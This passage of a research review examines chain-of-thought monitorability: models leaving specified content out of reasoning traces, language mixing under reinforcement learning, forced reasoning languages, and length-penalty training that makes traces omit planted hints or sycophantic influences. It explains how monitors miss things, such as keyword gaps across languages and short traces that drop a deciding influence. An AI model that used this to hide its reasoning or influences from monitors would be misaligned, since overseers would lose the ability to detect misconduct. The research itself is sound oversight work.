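Suppression matters most for oversight, because a model that can leave out a harmless word on request might also be able to leave out a sign of misconduct. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that, in AISI's pre-release tests of frontier models, many of the properties that monitoring depends on were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. According to 凤凰网科技, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words.

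AISI tested models with explicit instructions and gave no figures on how often they leave things out of their reasoning in ordinary use. Models' difficulty in leaving things out of long traces offers some protection when an agent works for hours, since a monitor may need only one revealing passage, but much less when the whole trace is a few paragraphs long.

A model can also avoid a word without hiding its reasoning. In another of Nishimura-Gasparian's examples, GPT-OSS-20B had to solve a problem about Heisenberg's uncertainty principle without writing "uncertainty", and it did so by not naming the principle. A physicist could presumably still follow the calculation, just as a reader can follow the television problem without the word "television". A high suppression score shows that a model can control its vocabulary, but researchers would need a separate test to find out whether a monitor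 had lost information it needed.

### Steerable traces and informative traces

Kwon and colleagues treat low compliance as a defect. Software can check the steps of a trace that follows a required structure, users can read a trace written in their language, and a word limit keeps the cost down. They also expect shortcuts and manipulation to be less likely in traces that follow instructions, though their experiments didn't test this. A company that has to explain its automated decisions has good reason to want this control, but at 15.6% compliance it can't rely on instructions to get it.

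OpenAI treats the same result as reassuring, because a clean trace is weaker evidence of good behaviour if the model can rewrite its trace at will. OpenAI says it avoids training directly on the traces of its frontier models, and in March it committed to publishing controllability scores for new models, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also acknowledges that low controllability doesn't guarantee informative traces, because training directly on traces could make them less informative in other ways.

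OpenAI's argument assumes that following harmless instructions draws on the same ability as hiding misconduct. Van Deventer and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. First, many of the low scores come from traces that break the instruction at the first word, but a model can open with "Okay" and still leave out something important later, so existing tests may underestimate the control that matters for oversight. Second, suppression seems to be a separate ability. Among 12 models, those that did well on one addition or style instruction tended to do well on the others (average rank correlation 0.61) but slightly worse on suppression (−0.29).

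The same study compared these scores with monitorability. In one test, a monitor had to identify from the trace which physics theorems a model had used. Models that were better at following addition and style instructions were easier to monitor, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.74, while models that were better at avoiding a given word were harder to monitor (−0.55). With 12 models, a correlation needs a magnitude of about 0.59 to be statistically significant at the 0.05 level, so most of these could be due to chance. On a test involving moral judgments, models that were better at any kind of control were easier to monitor, although nearly all the models scored close to the minimum on that test.

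If the separation holds up, the two aims conflict less than they seem to. Developers who deploy a model mostly want to control how the trace looks, such as numbered steps or a fixed layout, while people responsible for oversight mostly worry about what it omits. A model could in principle be good at formatting its trace and poor at keeping things out of it. But Nishimura-Gasparian's training improved compliance with both letter-case and word-avoidance instructions. The training examples included an instruction to avoid commas, which is a mild form of suppression, so the experiment can't show whether training on appearance alone would also improve word avoidance.

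A developer can often get the required form without controlling the trace. The model reasons in its usual way, and software or a second model then numbers, translates or restructures a copy, while the monitor reads the original. This is decoupling applied to the trace, and it carries the same risk that the second model will introduce errors. It also requires access to the full trace, which some providers don't give. It can't replace a word limit, because the model has already generated the whole trace before anyone can shorten it.

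## What does fixing the language of reasoning do to accuracy and faithfulness?

Many reasoning models answer in the user's language but reason in English or Chinese, and some mix languages within one trace. On the television problem, such a model might write "30 of 100 people own a television. 其中24%至少有四台, so the answer is 7.2%", where the Chinese means "of these, 24% have at least four". Developers may want the whole trace in one language so that users can check it. They can reward the model for using that language during training, block other languages during decoding, or write the first words of the trace in that language.

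### Why rewarding correct answers leads to mixing

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two reasoning models. The first, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, starting from a base model whose training text was mostly English and Chinese. Its reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the reasoning appeared between the required markers. Language had no effect on the reward, and the model sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one reasoning trace.

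The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares a model's attempts at the same question. It samples 16 responses and gives response i, with reward r_i, the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards).

Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose, for illustration, that 4 of the 16 attempts mix languages and 3 of those are correct, while 5 of the other 12 are correct. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The advantages add up to +2 for the mixed attempts and −2 for the single-language attempts. Training therefore makes mixing more common, even though the reward depends only on correctness.

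Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, examined saved versions of a small model from different points in its training. The model mixed languages more as training went on, and within the groups of attempts that GRPO compares, mixed responses scored better than single-language ones. All the attempts in a group answer the same question, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the higher scores, though mixing may have accompanied better reasoning without causing it.

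They also compared related models at different stages of training, using 500 competition mathematics problems in Chinese. They ignored formulas, which look the same in both languages.

| Model | Last main stage of training | Responses that switch language (%) | Tokens not in the prompt's language (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Predicting text | 14.8 | 1.42 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Human-written examples and human preferences | 8.8 | 0.23 |
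| QwQ-32B-Preview | Rewards for correct answers | 77.4 | 4.28 |
| QwQ-32B | Rewards for correct answers | 29.2 | 0.48 |

On the English versions of the same problems, none of these models switched languages in more than 0.6% of responses. The big increase in QwQ-32B-Preview fits the reward explanation, but Li and colleagues call it preliminary because the models' training also differed in other ways. They suspect Qwen's developers added a language constraint to the later QwQ-32B.

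Mixing is most common when the prompt is in neither English nor Chinese, and it increases with task difficulty. Reinforcement learning can also make a model stop reasoning in the prompt's language altogether. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) reports that during GRPO training, reasoning reverted to the language that dominated the base model's training data, and performance in low-resource languages (those with little training text) fell sharply.

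Many of the language switches in QwQ-32B-Preview's traces have plausible practical reasons. The most common kind replaces a short phrase. The English word "undefined", for example, is one token, while its two usual Chinese equivalents take two tokens each and are more ambiguous. Saving tokens could matter more under pressure to be brief, which has led some models to write in Chinese. Other switches bring in technical terms such as "Pythagorean identity", or stock phrases such as "wait a minute" and "Final Answer". When the model was stuck, it sometimes switched entirely to English, but it often still failed to solve the problem.

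### The language-consistency reward

For its second model, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-AI added a reward for staying in one language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought.

A 200-word trace with 190 words in the target language receives a language reward of 0.95, which is added to the rest of the reward. If all 16 responses to a question are correct, their correctness rewards are equal and cancel out in the GRPO formula, so the language reward determines which responses become more likely. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which magnifies even small differences. The pressure to use one language should therefore be strongest on questions that the model already answers reliably.

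DeepSeek-AI tested the effect of the language reward by training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. The reward kept the model's language consistency stable, whereas consistency declined steadily without it. Accuracy with the reward was about the same on mathematics and slightly lower on programming. Li and colleagues cite this as evidence that discouraging language mixing made DeepSeek-R1 less accurate, but the evidence is weak because the experiment used a model about a hundredth of DeepSeek-R1's size.

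The reward also doesn't prevent all switching. When Li and colleagues tested both models on Chinese problems, DeepSeek-R1 switched language in 27.1% of its responses and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 10.9%. They think this may be because they always took the most probable next token instead of sampling. But DeepSeek-R1 wrote a smaller share of its tokens outside Chinese, 0.38% against 0.82%. The two results are compatible with the reward working as designed, because it counts words, not switches, so a model can insert many short English phrases and lose little reward. A reader who knows only one language may therefore be unable to follow a trace with a high consistency score, since the few foreign words may include the decisive step.

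### Blocking the switch

To test whether mixing languages helps, Li and colleagues stopped QwQ-32B-Preview from switching to English on Chinese prompts. Their decoder masked every English word but still allowed formulas. Accuracy on the 500 competition problems fell by 5.6 percentage points (p = 0.0017). However, the same restriction improved accuracy on fill-in-the-blank problems from China's university entrance examination. Li and colleagues point out that the model would have seen such problems mostly in Chinese, so switching to English probably hurt its accuracy there.

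The masking itself may cause part of the 5.6-point loss, as with an enforced JSON grammar. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem. A model trained to reason only in Chinese might lose less.

Forcing reasoning into Latin script, or into the Han script used for Chinese, can raise accuracy, perhaps because the model can still use its best reasoning language. For a Hindi prompt, requiring Latin script rules out Hindi and moves the model towards English, whereas Li and colleagues' constraint took English away from a model that often chose it. In both cases, accuracy was higher when the model could use a language that suited the problem. The examination results also fit this explanation, since Chinese was the better language for those problems.

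The mix of scripts in a trace also closely matches the mix in the model's internal representations, so models may switch towards a language already active in their layers. That would explain why banning switching can be disruptive. A trace in another language could still be faithful, just as a bilingual person can think in one language and give an accurate account in another.

Li and colleagues then tried to allow only useful language switches. For many positions in a response, they generated one continuation with a switch and one without, and recorded whether the switch turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. They trained a small neural network to predict this effect from the model's internal activations, and used it to block or force switches as the model wrote. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.6 points on the competition problems and 2.9 on the examination problems, with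 standard deviations of 1.0 and 2.1 points across five ways of splitting the data. Even on the examination problems, where a complete ban on English had helped, about two-thirds of the interventions encouraged English.

These gains are too small and variable to show that the network had learned which switches help. On the examination problems, the network's score for telling good switches from bad ones was close to zero. Changing any word early in a long solution can also change the final answer by chance. A useful control would replace words with synonyms in the same language and measure how often the answer changes.

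### Forcing the user's language

A reasoning trace in the language that suits the model may be useless to a user who speaks neither English nor Chinese. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, tested six open reasoning models on 370 mathematics and science questions in 11 languages. They first asked for a particular reasoning language in the prompt, then also started the trace with a sentence such as "By request, I will start thinking in Thai", translated into that language. The results for the two largest models, both with 32 billion parameters, were as follows:

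| Model and test | Trace in requested language, asked (%) | Trace in requested language, forced (%) | Accuracy, asked (%) | Accuracy, forced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, AIME | 46.3 | 97.9 | 25.5 | 17.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, GPQA | 42.3 | 96.6 | 40.3 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, MGSM | 94.0 | 98.8 | 70.2 | 71.7 |
| Skywork-OR1, AIME | 32.9 | 95.8 | 44.8 | 29.6 |
| Skywork-OR1, GPQA | 32.8 | 94.7 | 53.6 | 39.8 |
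| Skywork-OR1, MGSM | 83.1 | 98.6 | 75.4 | 71.9 |

The distilled model is a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Both models lost about a third of their correct answers on AIME, the hard competition test, while the four smaller models lost between 44% and 52%. The distilled model gained slightly on MGSM, a set of translated grade-school mathematics problems, but this shows little about the effect of forcing the language because the model already used the requested language 94% of the time.

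When the models did not reason in the requested language, they used English or Chinese. On AIME questions written in Japanese, the distilled 32-billion-parameter model, when asked to reason in Japanese, used Chinese 80% of the time and Japanese 9%. When asked for French, it used English almost every time, as did the full-size DeepSeek-R1. Most of the accuracy loss in the table therefore reflects moving away from English or Chinese rather than no longer mixing languages.

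Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 translated solutions raised its use of the requested language to nearly 100% for Thai and Telugu and about 80% for Japanese. Accuracy still fell, and training on 250 examples recovered little of the lost accuracy. Machine translation may have contributed to the loss, because the model would have learned any mistakes in the translated solutions.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the same two methods on four-option general-knowledge questions and reported results for each language. Each cell in the table below gives the accuracy percentage, followed in parentheses by the percentage of sentences in the trace that were in the prompt's language.

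| Prompt language | Qwen3-14B, asked | Qwen3-14B, forced | R1-Llama-70B, asked | R1-Llama-70B, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 77 (96) | 71 (96) | 84 (95) | 86 (95) |
| German | 74 (1) | 64 (89) | 78 (5) | 76 (81) |
| Chinese | 71 (67) | 70 (90) | 76 (86) | 76 (87) |
| Bengali | 69 (0) | 52 (91) | 51 (1) | 62 (91) |
| Swahili | 48 (2) | 24 (96) | 63 (6) | 62 (90) |
| Yoruba | 42 (7) | 20 (91) | 40 (9) | 36 (94) |

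Qwen3-14B's losses were largest in Swahili and Yoruba, where forcing the reasoning language reduced its accuracy to the level of guessing. It also lost six points in English, although its traces were already in English. The forced opening therefore seems to lower accuracy somewhat by itself, and the ten-point loss in German probably overstates how much reasoning in German lowers accuracy.

The trade-off isn't inevitable. When Zhao and colleagues forced R1-Llama-70B to reason in the prompt's language, its average accuracy across all 15 languages rose from about 69% to 71%, with a gain of 11 points in Bengali. The model's size may have helped, and so may the questions, which depend more on knowledge than on long calculations. The losses that Qi and colleagues found also varied with the questions, and were much larger on AIME than on grade-school problems.

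### Training models to reason in the user's language

A forced opening makes a model do something it rarely did in training. In *Building Multilingual Bridges*, Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026) instead trained a 3.35-billion-parameter model, Tiny Aya L2-Thinker, to reason in the language of the prompt from the start. The training data combined a large set of English reasoning traces, a few thousand translated traces in each of 44 other languages, and ordinary questions and answers in 67 languages. The researchers also trained a second model on the same data with all the reasoning in English, so comparing the two gives a fairly direct measure of the effect of reasoning language.

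This table compares them on prompts in languages other than English. Accuracy on the writing test is a language model judge's score, converted to a scale of 0 to 100.

| Test | Accuracy, English-reasoning twin | Accuracy, L2-Thinker | L2-Thinker traces in prompt's language (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder mathematics (PolyMath) | 18.6 | 11.1 | 94.9 |
| Open-ended writing | 85.3 | 85.8 | 95.2 |
| Following detailed instructions | 52.8 | 50.7 | 96.8 |
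| Everyday physical reasoning | 72.3 | 70.7 | 98.3 |
| Culturally specific questions | 42.6 | 39.8 | 93.8 |

Accuracy also fell by no more than two or three points on grade-school mathematics. But on PolyMath, L2-Thinker scored 7.5 points below its twin, with 40% fewer correct answers. Neither model was trained with reinforcement learning, which usually helps with competition mathematics, so it's unclear whether more training would close that gap.

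In Mofakhami and colleagues' experiments, the English-reasoning twin scored slightly higher on the culturally specific questions and on the physical-reasoning test, whose questions also draw on local culture. They suggest that reasoning in the user's language could help with cultural knowledge, because a model may have learned facts about a region mainly in the local language, but their results don't show this benefit.

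For comparison, the researchers tried to make Qwen3.5-4B, a recent model of similar size that learned to reason in English, reason in the prompt's language. Asking for this in the prompt hardly changed its reasoning language on some tests. Starting the trace with a translated phrase worked much better, but lowered accuracy by about 12 points on both PolyMath and open-ended writing. Many of the forced traces got stuck repeating the same text, which can use up all 32,000 tokens before the model gives an answer. These loops may explain some of the lost accuracy, much as truncation in Fan's tests exaggerated the accuracy lost to JSON.

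The difference between training and forcing was largest in languages with the least text on the web. Qwen3.5-4B with a forced opening was slightly more accurate than L2-Thinker in the best-resourced languages (61.5% against 58.8%) but more than 25 percentage points less accurate in the least-resourced ones. Magistral-Small-24B, a larger model trained with a language-consistency reward, reasoned in the prompt's language 72% of the time in the best-resourced languages and 5% in the least-resourced. The reward seems to have had little effect on languages far from those used in its training.

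Rewarding a model for using the right language can also leave it weak at other tasks if the training tasks are too narrow. Another research group trained M-Thinker-7B by reinforcement learning on mathematics in five languages. It scored 32.6% on PolyMath, almost three times L2-Thinker's score, but only 30 out of 100 on open-ended writing. In a smaller experiment by Mofakhami and colleagues, a model trained on ten languages besides English was as accurate as models trained on one or two, and it more often reasoned in the prompt's language when the training data had no reasoning traces in that language.

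L2-Thinker learned to write in Swahili from translations of another model's English reasoning, so it could in principle imitate the style of those translations without using what it writes to reach its answers. Checking this would require editing its reasoning traces and seeing whether its answers change.

### Swapping and damaging traces

Zhao and colleagues did this with models that had not had such training. They used grade-school math problems and a 14-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. They took the forced traces the model had written for a question in one language, placed them after the same question in another language, and told the model to answer immediately.

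The model answered nearly 90% of the Chinese questions correctly with its own Chinese traces, but 40% with traces it had written in Telugu. On the Telugu questions, accuracy rose from about 28% with Telugu traces to 87% with Chinese ones. On the English questions, it fell from roughly 84% with English traces to 33% with Swahili ones. The trace therefore strongly affected the answer, and most of the weakness in Telugu and Swahili came from the reasoning the model wrote rather than from its understanding of the question.

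The question's language also affected accuracy. Given the same Swahili traces, the model answered 33% of questions correctly in English but 26% in Swahili, so it sometimes recovered from a bad trace when the question was in English.

Zhao and colleagues also measured whether the same questions stayed correct after a swap. They divided the number of questions answered correctly both before and after by the number answered correctly at least once. If a model gets 80 questions right with each set of traces but only 70 are the same, the score is 70/90, or 0.78. Scores were higher between similar languages, such as English and German, than between distant ones. A model can therefore be equally accurate in two languages but get different questions wrong, and a developer who checks its reasoning in English can't assume that it will answer the same questions correctly in Bengali.

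The swaps prove less because the model was told to answer at once. It had no chance to redo the calculation, and many traces already contained a final number that it could copy. The swaps show that the text can determine the answer, but not that the text fully explains how the model reached its original answer. A model influenced by a professor's hint could write a Chinese trace that omits the hint, and that trace would still affect the answer to the Telugu question.

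In two other tests, Zhao and colleagues damaged the model's own traces by either removing the last third or changing a number in the final sentence. The table gives results for the 32-billion-parameter distilled model. The first two columns of figures show the share of its original accuracy that the model lost, and the last shows how often it answered with the false number.

| Language | Lost when the last third is removed (%) | Lost when the final number is changed (%) | Answers matching the false number (%) |
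|---|---|---|---|
| English | 27 | 16 | 12 |
| German | 35 | 65 | 43 |
| Chinese | 16 | 71 | 59 |
| Thai | 25 | 75 | 61 |
| Swahili | 43 | 73 | 60 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models rely on their traces more in languages other than English. The false-number test supports this for the model in the table, but the result has another possible explanation. Only the last sentence of the trace was wrong, so a model that didn't repeat the false number may have relied on the correct steps before it. The model may therefore follow its English traces more closely and merely copy the last number in other languages. Removing the last third of the trace affected English about as much as Thai, which also suggests that the model wasn't ignoring its English traces.

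The pattern varies between models too. A 70-billion-parameter distilled model gave the false number in 24% of English cases but 7% of Chinese ones, and Qwen3-14B rarely gave it in any language. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the Qwen3 models' training data included the test questions. But a model that had memorized the answers should also stay accurate without the end of its trace, and Qwen3-14B lost 79% of its accuracy in English when the last third was removed. It may have needed the last third to reach an answer, or it may have failed to produce one after the cut.

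For most of the distilled models, removing the last third of the reasoning did less harm than changing one number. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models may finish the reasoning internally. A simpler possibility is that the answer had already appeared, since reasoning models often reach a result and then check it at length. Checking whether the remaining two-thirds contained the correct number would help distinguish these explanations.

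In low-resource languages, damaging the reasoning trace can improve accuracy. Removing the last third of the 32-billion-parameter model's Telugu traces raised its accuracy from about 18% to 40%. The final part of those traces was apparently leading the model away from correct answers it could have reached. This reasoning influenced the answers but made them less accurate, so a faithful trace in the user's language isn't necessarily a sign of good reasoning.

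### Does a mixed trace only need translating?

In most of the language switches that Li and colleagues describe, the information is still in the text. A person or language model that knows both languages can follow a Chinese sentence containing the words "polynomial long division". The main risk is that a monitor handles only one of the languages, as when a keyword search for "professor" misses 教授.

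Zhao and colleagues' swaps provide some evidence that translation preserves the useful content of a trace. When they translated Swahili or Telugu traces into English before placing them after questions in other languages, the model usually answered more accurately than with the originals. The originals therefore contained some usable reasoning, but the model had trouble reading it in those languages. A monitor built on a similar model would probably have the same trouble and might also do better with a translation.

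Users could read a translated copy of the trace, which would avoid the accuracy loss from forcing the model to reason in their language. However, a translator can introduce its own errors, for example by turning an ambiguous Chinese term into a precise English one. If the model misunderstood a Swahili question when it switched to English, the misunderstanding should often be visible in the trace.

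A direct test of monitoring would plant the same hints in questions in several languages and give the same monitor three kinds of trace: the original, its English translation, and one the model wrote in English. If the monitor did better on the translation than on the original, that would mean it had trouble with the language. If it did equally badly on those two but well on the trace written in English, either the model had left the hint out when it wrote in the other language or the translator had lost it. The test would also have to record how often the hint changed the answer in each language, because a model that reasons poorly in Swahili may be easier to sway in Swahili.

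## Does shorter reasoning leave out what drove the answer?

Developers pay for every token in a reasoning trace, and users wait while the model writes it, so developers have a strong incentive to shorten it. They can request brevity when the model runs, with an instruction, a token budget or an effort setting, or they can train the model to be brief. They can easily drop a request for the questions that matter most, but training changes how the model reasons about everything, including tasks unlike those it trained on.

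Whether a short trace leaves out too much depends on what the reader needs from it. Suppose a model answers the television question with 7.2% only because the prompt mentioned that a colleague had got that figure. One sentence in the trace could reveal this, but a reader who wants to check a ten-step derivation needs all ten steps. Lewis-Lim and colleagues draw the same contrast between a complex medical diagnosis, which may take thousands of tokens to explain, and a user's influence on an answer, which a model can disclose in a sentence. Pressure to be brief could therefore remove most of a derivation and still leave room to disclose such an influence, though the model may not do so.

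### Asking for brevity

*Chain of Draft* (2025), by Xu, Xie and colleagues, introduced one of the best-known terse prompts. The prompt tells the model to think step by step but keep only a draft of at most five words for each step. For the television question, a model might write "30% own one; 24% of those; 0.3 × 0.24 = 0.072". On GSM8K, the prompt cut GPT-4o's output by almost four-fifths and lowered its accuracy from about 95% to 91%.

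The five-word limit applies to each step, not to the number of steps, so a draft can still contain the whole derivation. Five words are also enough to acknowledge a hint, as in "professor favours D". Xu and colleagues measured accuracy, length and response time, so their results don't show whether a model would mention a professor's hint that had changed its answer.

A token budget can be a hard cap or an instruction in the prompt. A hard cap cuts off the output at a fixed length, even in the middle of a calculation, and this truncation caused much of the accuracy loss in some of the JSON experiments. An instruction lets the model plan for the limit, but reasoning models often don't follow instructions about their reasoning traces.

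Many reasoning models also have an effort setting, such as low, medium or high. Higher settings make the model reason for longer but don't specify an exact number of tokens.

### More effort gives a monitor more to read

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarises what Guan and colleagues found in *Monitoring Monitorability* when they varied reasoning effort. They used 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. In some, they planted a hint and checked whether a monitor could tell that the hint had changed the model's answer. Others used problems with only a few possible solutions, and the monitor had to identify which one the model had used. The rest tested whether a monitor could predict a measurable property of the output, such as whether the model had cheated on the tests for its code.

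Monitorability improved as models reasoned for longer. This may be because a longer trace has more chances to mention what a monitor is looking for, or because the model does more of its computation in writing. The relationship between length and monitorability can't distinguish between these explanations. Longer reasoning also didn't guarantee high monitorability, which was very low on Scruples, a test of whether models give in to a user's view on a moral question.

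Guan and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. A larger model does more computation for each token, so it may be able to do more of its reasoning without writing it down. They pretrained a family of models with amounts of compute spanning a factor of 100, then trained each one with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. They ran every model at several effort settings and compared monitorability at equal average scores on three capability tests.

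A developer who plans to run a large model at low reasoning effort could generally get similar capability and better monitorability from a smaller model at higher effort. The smaller model would use more compute because it has to write many more tokens. Using that extra compute to run the large model at higher effort would give slightly higher capability but less monitorability. OpenAI calls what the developer gives up by choosing the smaller model a "monitorability tax."

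The size of this tax is uncertain. Guan and colleagues trained each size of model only once, and the medium one was a noticeable outlier. They also interpolated between measured effort settings for many of the comparisons. The capability tests resembled the training tasks, so the trade-off may differ on other tasks. The comparison also doesn't account for how long users wait.

Developers can also keep effort low and ask for more reasoning only when a response looks suspicious. Guan and colleagues asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had meaningfully used the hint, with the original trace still in context. Letting the monitor read the new reasoning improved monitorability, especially for responses written at low effort, and repeating the question improved it further. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's reply to the follow-up. These results are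 preliminary, and the new reasoning may partly be a reconstruction, since a model that reads its own short trace could guess why it chose an answer, as an outside reader would.

The models in these tests are now about a year old or more. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that the model is less monitorable than earlier ones on the company's standard evaluations. A trace long enough for monitoring GPT-5 may be too short for monitoring a newer model.

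### Three rewards for shorter reasoning

Lewis-Lim and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison of methods that train models to be brief. They applied three methods to Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B-Think, using 2,223 competition mathematics problems. In the formulas below, c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and |y| is the response length in tokens.

ThinkPrune cuts every response off at L tokens and then checks the answer:

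r = 1 if the text up to token L gives a correct answer, and 0 otherwise.

The limit was 4,000 tokens, or 3,000 for Qwen3-8B, whose responses already averaged fewer than 4,000. Correct responses of 500 and 2,900 tokens earned the same reward.

L1 adds a target length b to the prompt, as in "Think for 1,000 tokens", and penalises any difference from it:

r = c − α · | b − |y| |

The constant α sets the strength of the penalty. With a target of 1,000, responses of 700 and 1,300 tokens each lose 300α. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested the trained models with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens.

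The group length penalty (GLP) compares a response with the model's other attempts at the same problem. If the shortest attempt has n_min tokens and the longest has n_max, then

λ = 0.5 − (|y| − n_min) / (n_max − n_min)

r = c + β·λ if the answer is correct, and r = β·min(0, λ) if it is wrong.

The constant β again sets the strength of the pressure. For attempts of 400, 700 and 1,000 tokens, λ is 0.5, 0 and −0.5, so a correct 400-token attempt gets a bonus and a correct 1,000-token attempt gets a penalty. Wrong answers can get the penalty but not the bonus, so the model gains nothing from a quick guess. If all the attempts later shrink to between 200 and 400 tokens, a 400-token attempt gets the full penalty instead of the full bonus.

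The next table gives each model's accuracy on 500 competition mathematics problems, with the average number of reasoning tokens in parentheses. The L1 results for Qwen3-8B come from only 100 problems.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% (4,406) | 89% (5,497) | 92% (5,050) |
| ThinkPrune | 91% (1,781) | 93% (1,061) | 93% (3,410) |
| GLP | 91% (855) | 90% (893) | 90% (1,467) |
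| L1, target 512 | 68% (347) | 69% (436) | 68% (1,231) |
| L1, target 1,000 | 70% (429) | 75% (752) | 71% (1,292) |
| L1, target 3,000 | 87% (2,687) | 87% (2,474) | 67% (1,422) |

ThinkPrune and GLP removed between a third and five-sixths of the reasoning and changed accuracy by at most four points. L1 lowered accuracy much more, and length alone can't explain the difference. Olmo wrote about 1,450 tokens both after GLP and after L1 with the 3,000-token target, but scored 90% after GLP and 67% after L1. Olmo also barely learned to follow L1's length targets, since raising the target from 512 to 3,000 tokens lengthened its reasoning by less than 200 tokens.

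### Predicting answers from shorter traces

Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured faithfulness with NSG, which scores how much a trace helps a predictor guess the model's answers to related questions. Most questions asked for a prediction about a person, such as whether a patient has diabetes or an employee will leave. The rest asked which group of people a self-driving car should spare. The table shows NSG in per cent, followed in parentheses by the ceiling set by the model's own consistency.

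| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 (66.4) | 32.7 (64.0) | 38.4 (73.0) |
| ThinkPrune | 29.6 (68.8) | 29.0 (60.9) | 38.5 (72.7) |
| GLP | 33.1 (67.5) | 23.0 (49.2) | 29.7 (62.3) |
| L1, target 512 | 30.6 (65.5) | 24.6 (60.5) | 21.5 (50.4) |
| L1, target 1,000 | 26.4 (61.9) | 24.3 (59.7) | 21.3 (51.5) |
| L1, target 3,000 | 25.3 (59.1) | 26.4 (57.7) | 20.3 (47.1) |

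NSG was significantly lower after training in 11 of the 15 settings. The largest losses were in Olmo, where L1 shortened the reasoning by about 70% and roughly halved NSG. But GLP shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65% and raised its NSG from 29.8% to 33.1%, though the confidence intervals for those two scores overlap slightly, so the improvement may be small. ThinkPrune cut the same model's reasoning by 42% without reducing NSG.

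Length predicted the losses poorly. Qwen3-8B scored lower with the 3,000-token target than with the 512-token one. Across the 15 settings, the change in NSG correlated less strongly with the change in length (ρ = 0.46) than with the change in consistency (ρ = 0.87). To measure consistency, the researchers sampled ten answers to each question and counted how many matched the most common one.

In one dataset, the models judged whether women had diabetes. Before length training, Olmo answered yes for every patient with diabetic glucose levels and no for 99% of the others, and it named glucose as the deciding factor in its traces. After L1 training, with a 1,000-token target, it answered yes for 91% of patients with diabetic glucose, about half of those with prediabetic glucose and a quarter of those with normal glucose. It still described prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor in its traces,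 but its answers no longer followed it reliably. NSG on this dataset fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

The ceilings in the table give a rough idea of how much of each loss came from inconsistency. Before training, Qwen3-4B's NSG of 32.7% was about 51% of its ceiling. GLP lowered the ceiling to 49.2%, so NSG would have fallen to about 25% if it had stayed at 51% of the ceiling. It fell to 23.0%, so the lower ceiling accounts for about 80% of the loss. The lower ceiling accounts for more than half of the loss in eight of the 11 settings where NSG fell, but only about a quarter for Qwen3-4B with L1 targets of 512 and 1,000 tokens. In those two settings, most of the loss came from traces that had become less useful to the predictors.

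The strong correlation between NSG and consistency is partly built into the measure, because consistency determines the ceiling. The correlation also doesn't show that shorter traces made the answers erratic. L1 lowered mathematics accuracy by more than 20 points in several settings, so the answers may have become erratic because training weakened the model in general. A better test would compare models with equal accuracy after training. Consistency did not always fall, either. On a bank-marketing dataset, L1 made Qwen3-4B more consistent and raised its NSG by around 20 points.

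Length training also made traces less informative when a small change in the question changed the model's answer. On such questions, even the original traces lowered the predictors' accuracy by 2 to 3 points. For example, Olmo answered no for a patient with low genetic risk of diabetes and yes for an otherwise identical patient with medium risk. In its trace for the first patient, Olmo considered genetic risk, set it aside and named glucose as the main factor. All three predictors that read the trace wrongly expected a no for the second patient, while all three that had not read it correctly expected a yes. Length training lowered accuracy by a further 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 settings.

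### Revealing a user's or colleague's influence

Shorter traces did much better at revealing influences the researchers had planted. In the sycophancy test, a model helped a user with a decision after learning the user's views, either from a plain summary or from material such as emails and browsing history. A monitor that saw only the trace judged whether those views had shaped the answer. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version on g-mean², although some traces were 70% shorter. Even the shortest traces typically opened by summarising the user's profile and connecting it to the answer, and one began a thought with "Since Greg is left leaning".

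The second test used 150 medical questions. The researchers added a sentence claiming that most colleagues favoured a particular wrong option, or that doctors gave that diagnosis most often. Most trained models lost 0.1 or less on g-mean². But with the 512-token target, all three models lost more than 0.2, and Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

The difference between the tests may come from what each task requires. Advising Greg involves writing about him, even in a short trace, but a clinical argument doesn't need the colleagues' opinion, so it is easy to leave out. In one question, a teenager developed rigid muscles and a high temperature after surgery, and the planted sentence favoured cyproheptadine over the correct treatment, dantrolene. Both the original Qwen3-8B and the version with the 512-token target chose cyproheptadine. The original model's trace gave the planted sentence as the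 reason, while the shortened trace gave only a clinical argument for the drug.

The damage depended more on how much training had shortened a model's reasoning than on how short it ended up. Olmo with the 512-token target scored 0.49, while Qwen3-8B after ThinkPrune scored 0.83, even though Olmo's traces were still longer. Olmo's traces had been much longer before they were shortened. A company therefore can't assume that one minimum trace length will be safe for every model.

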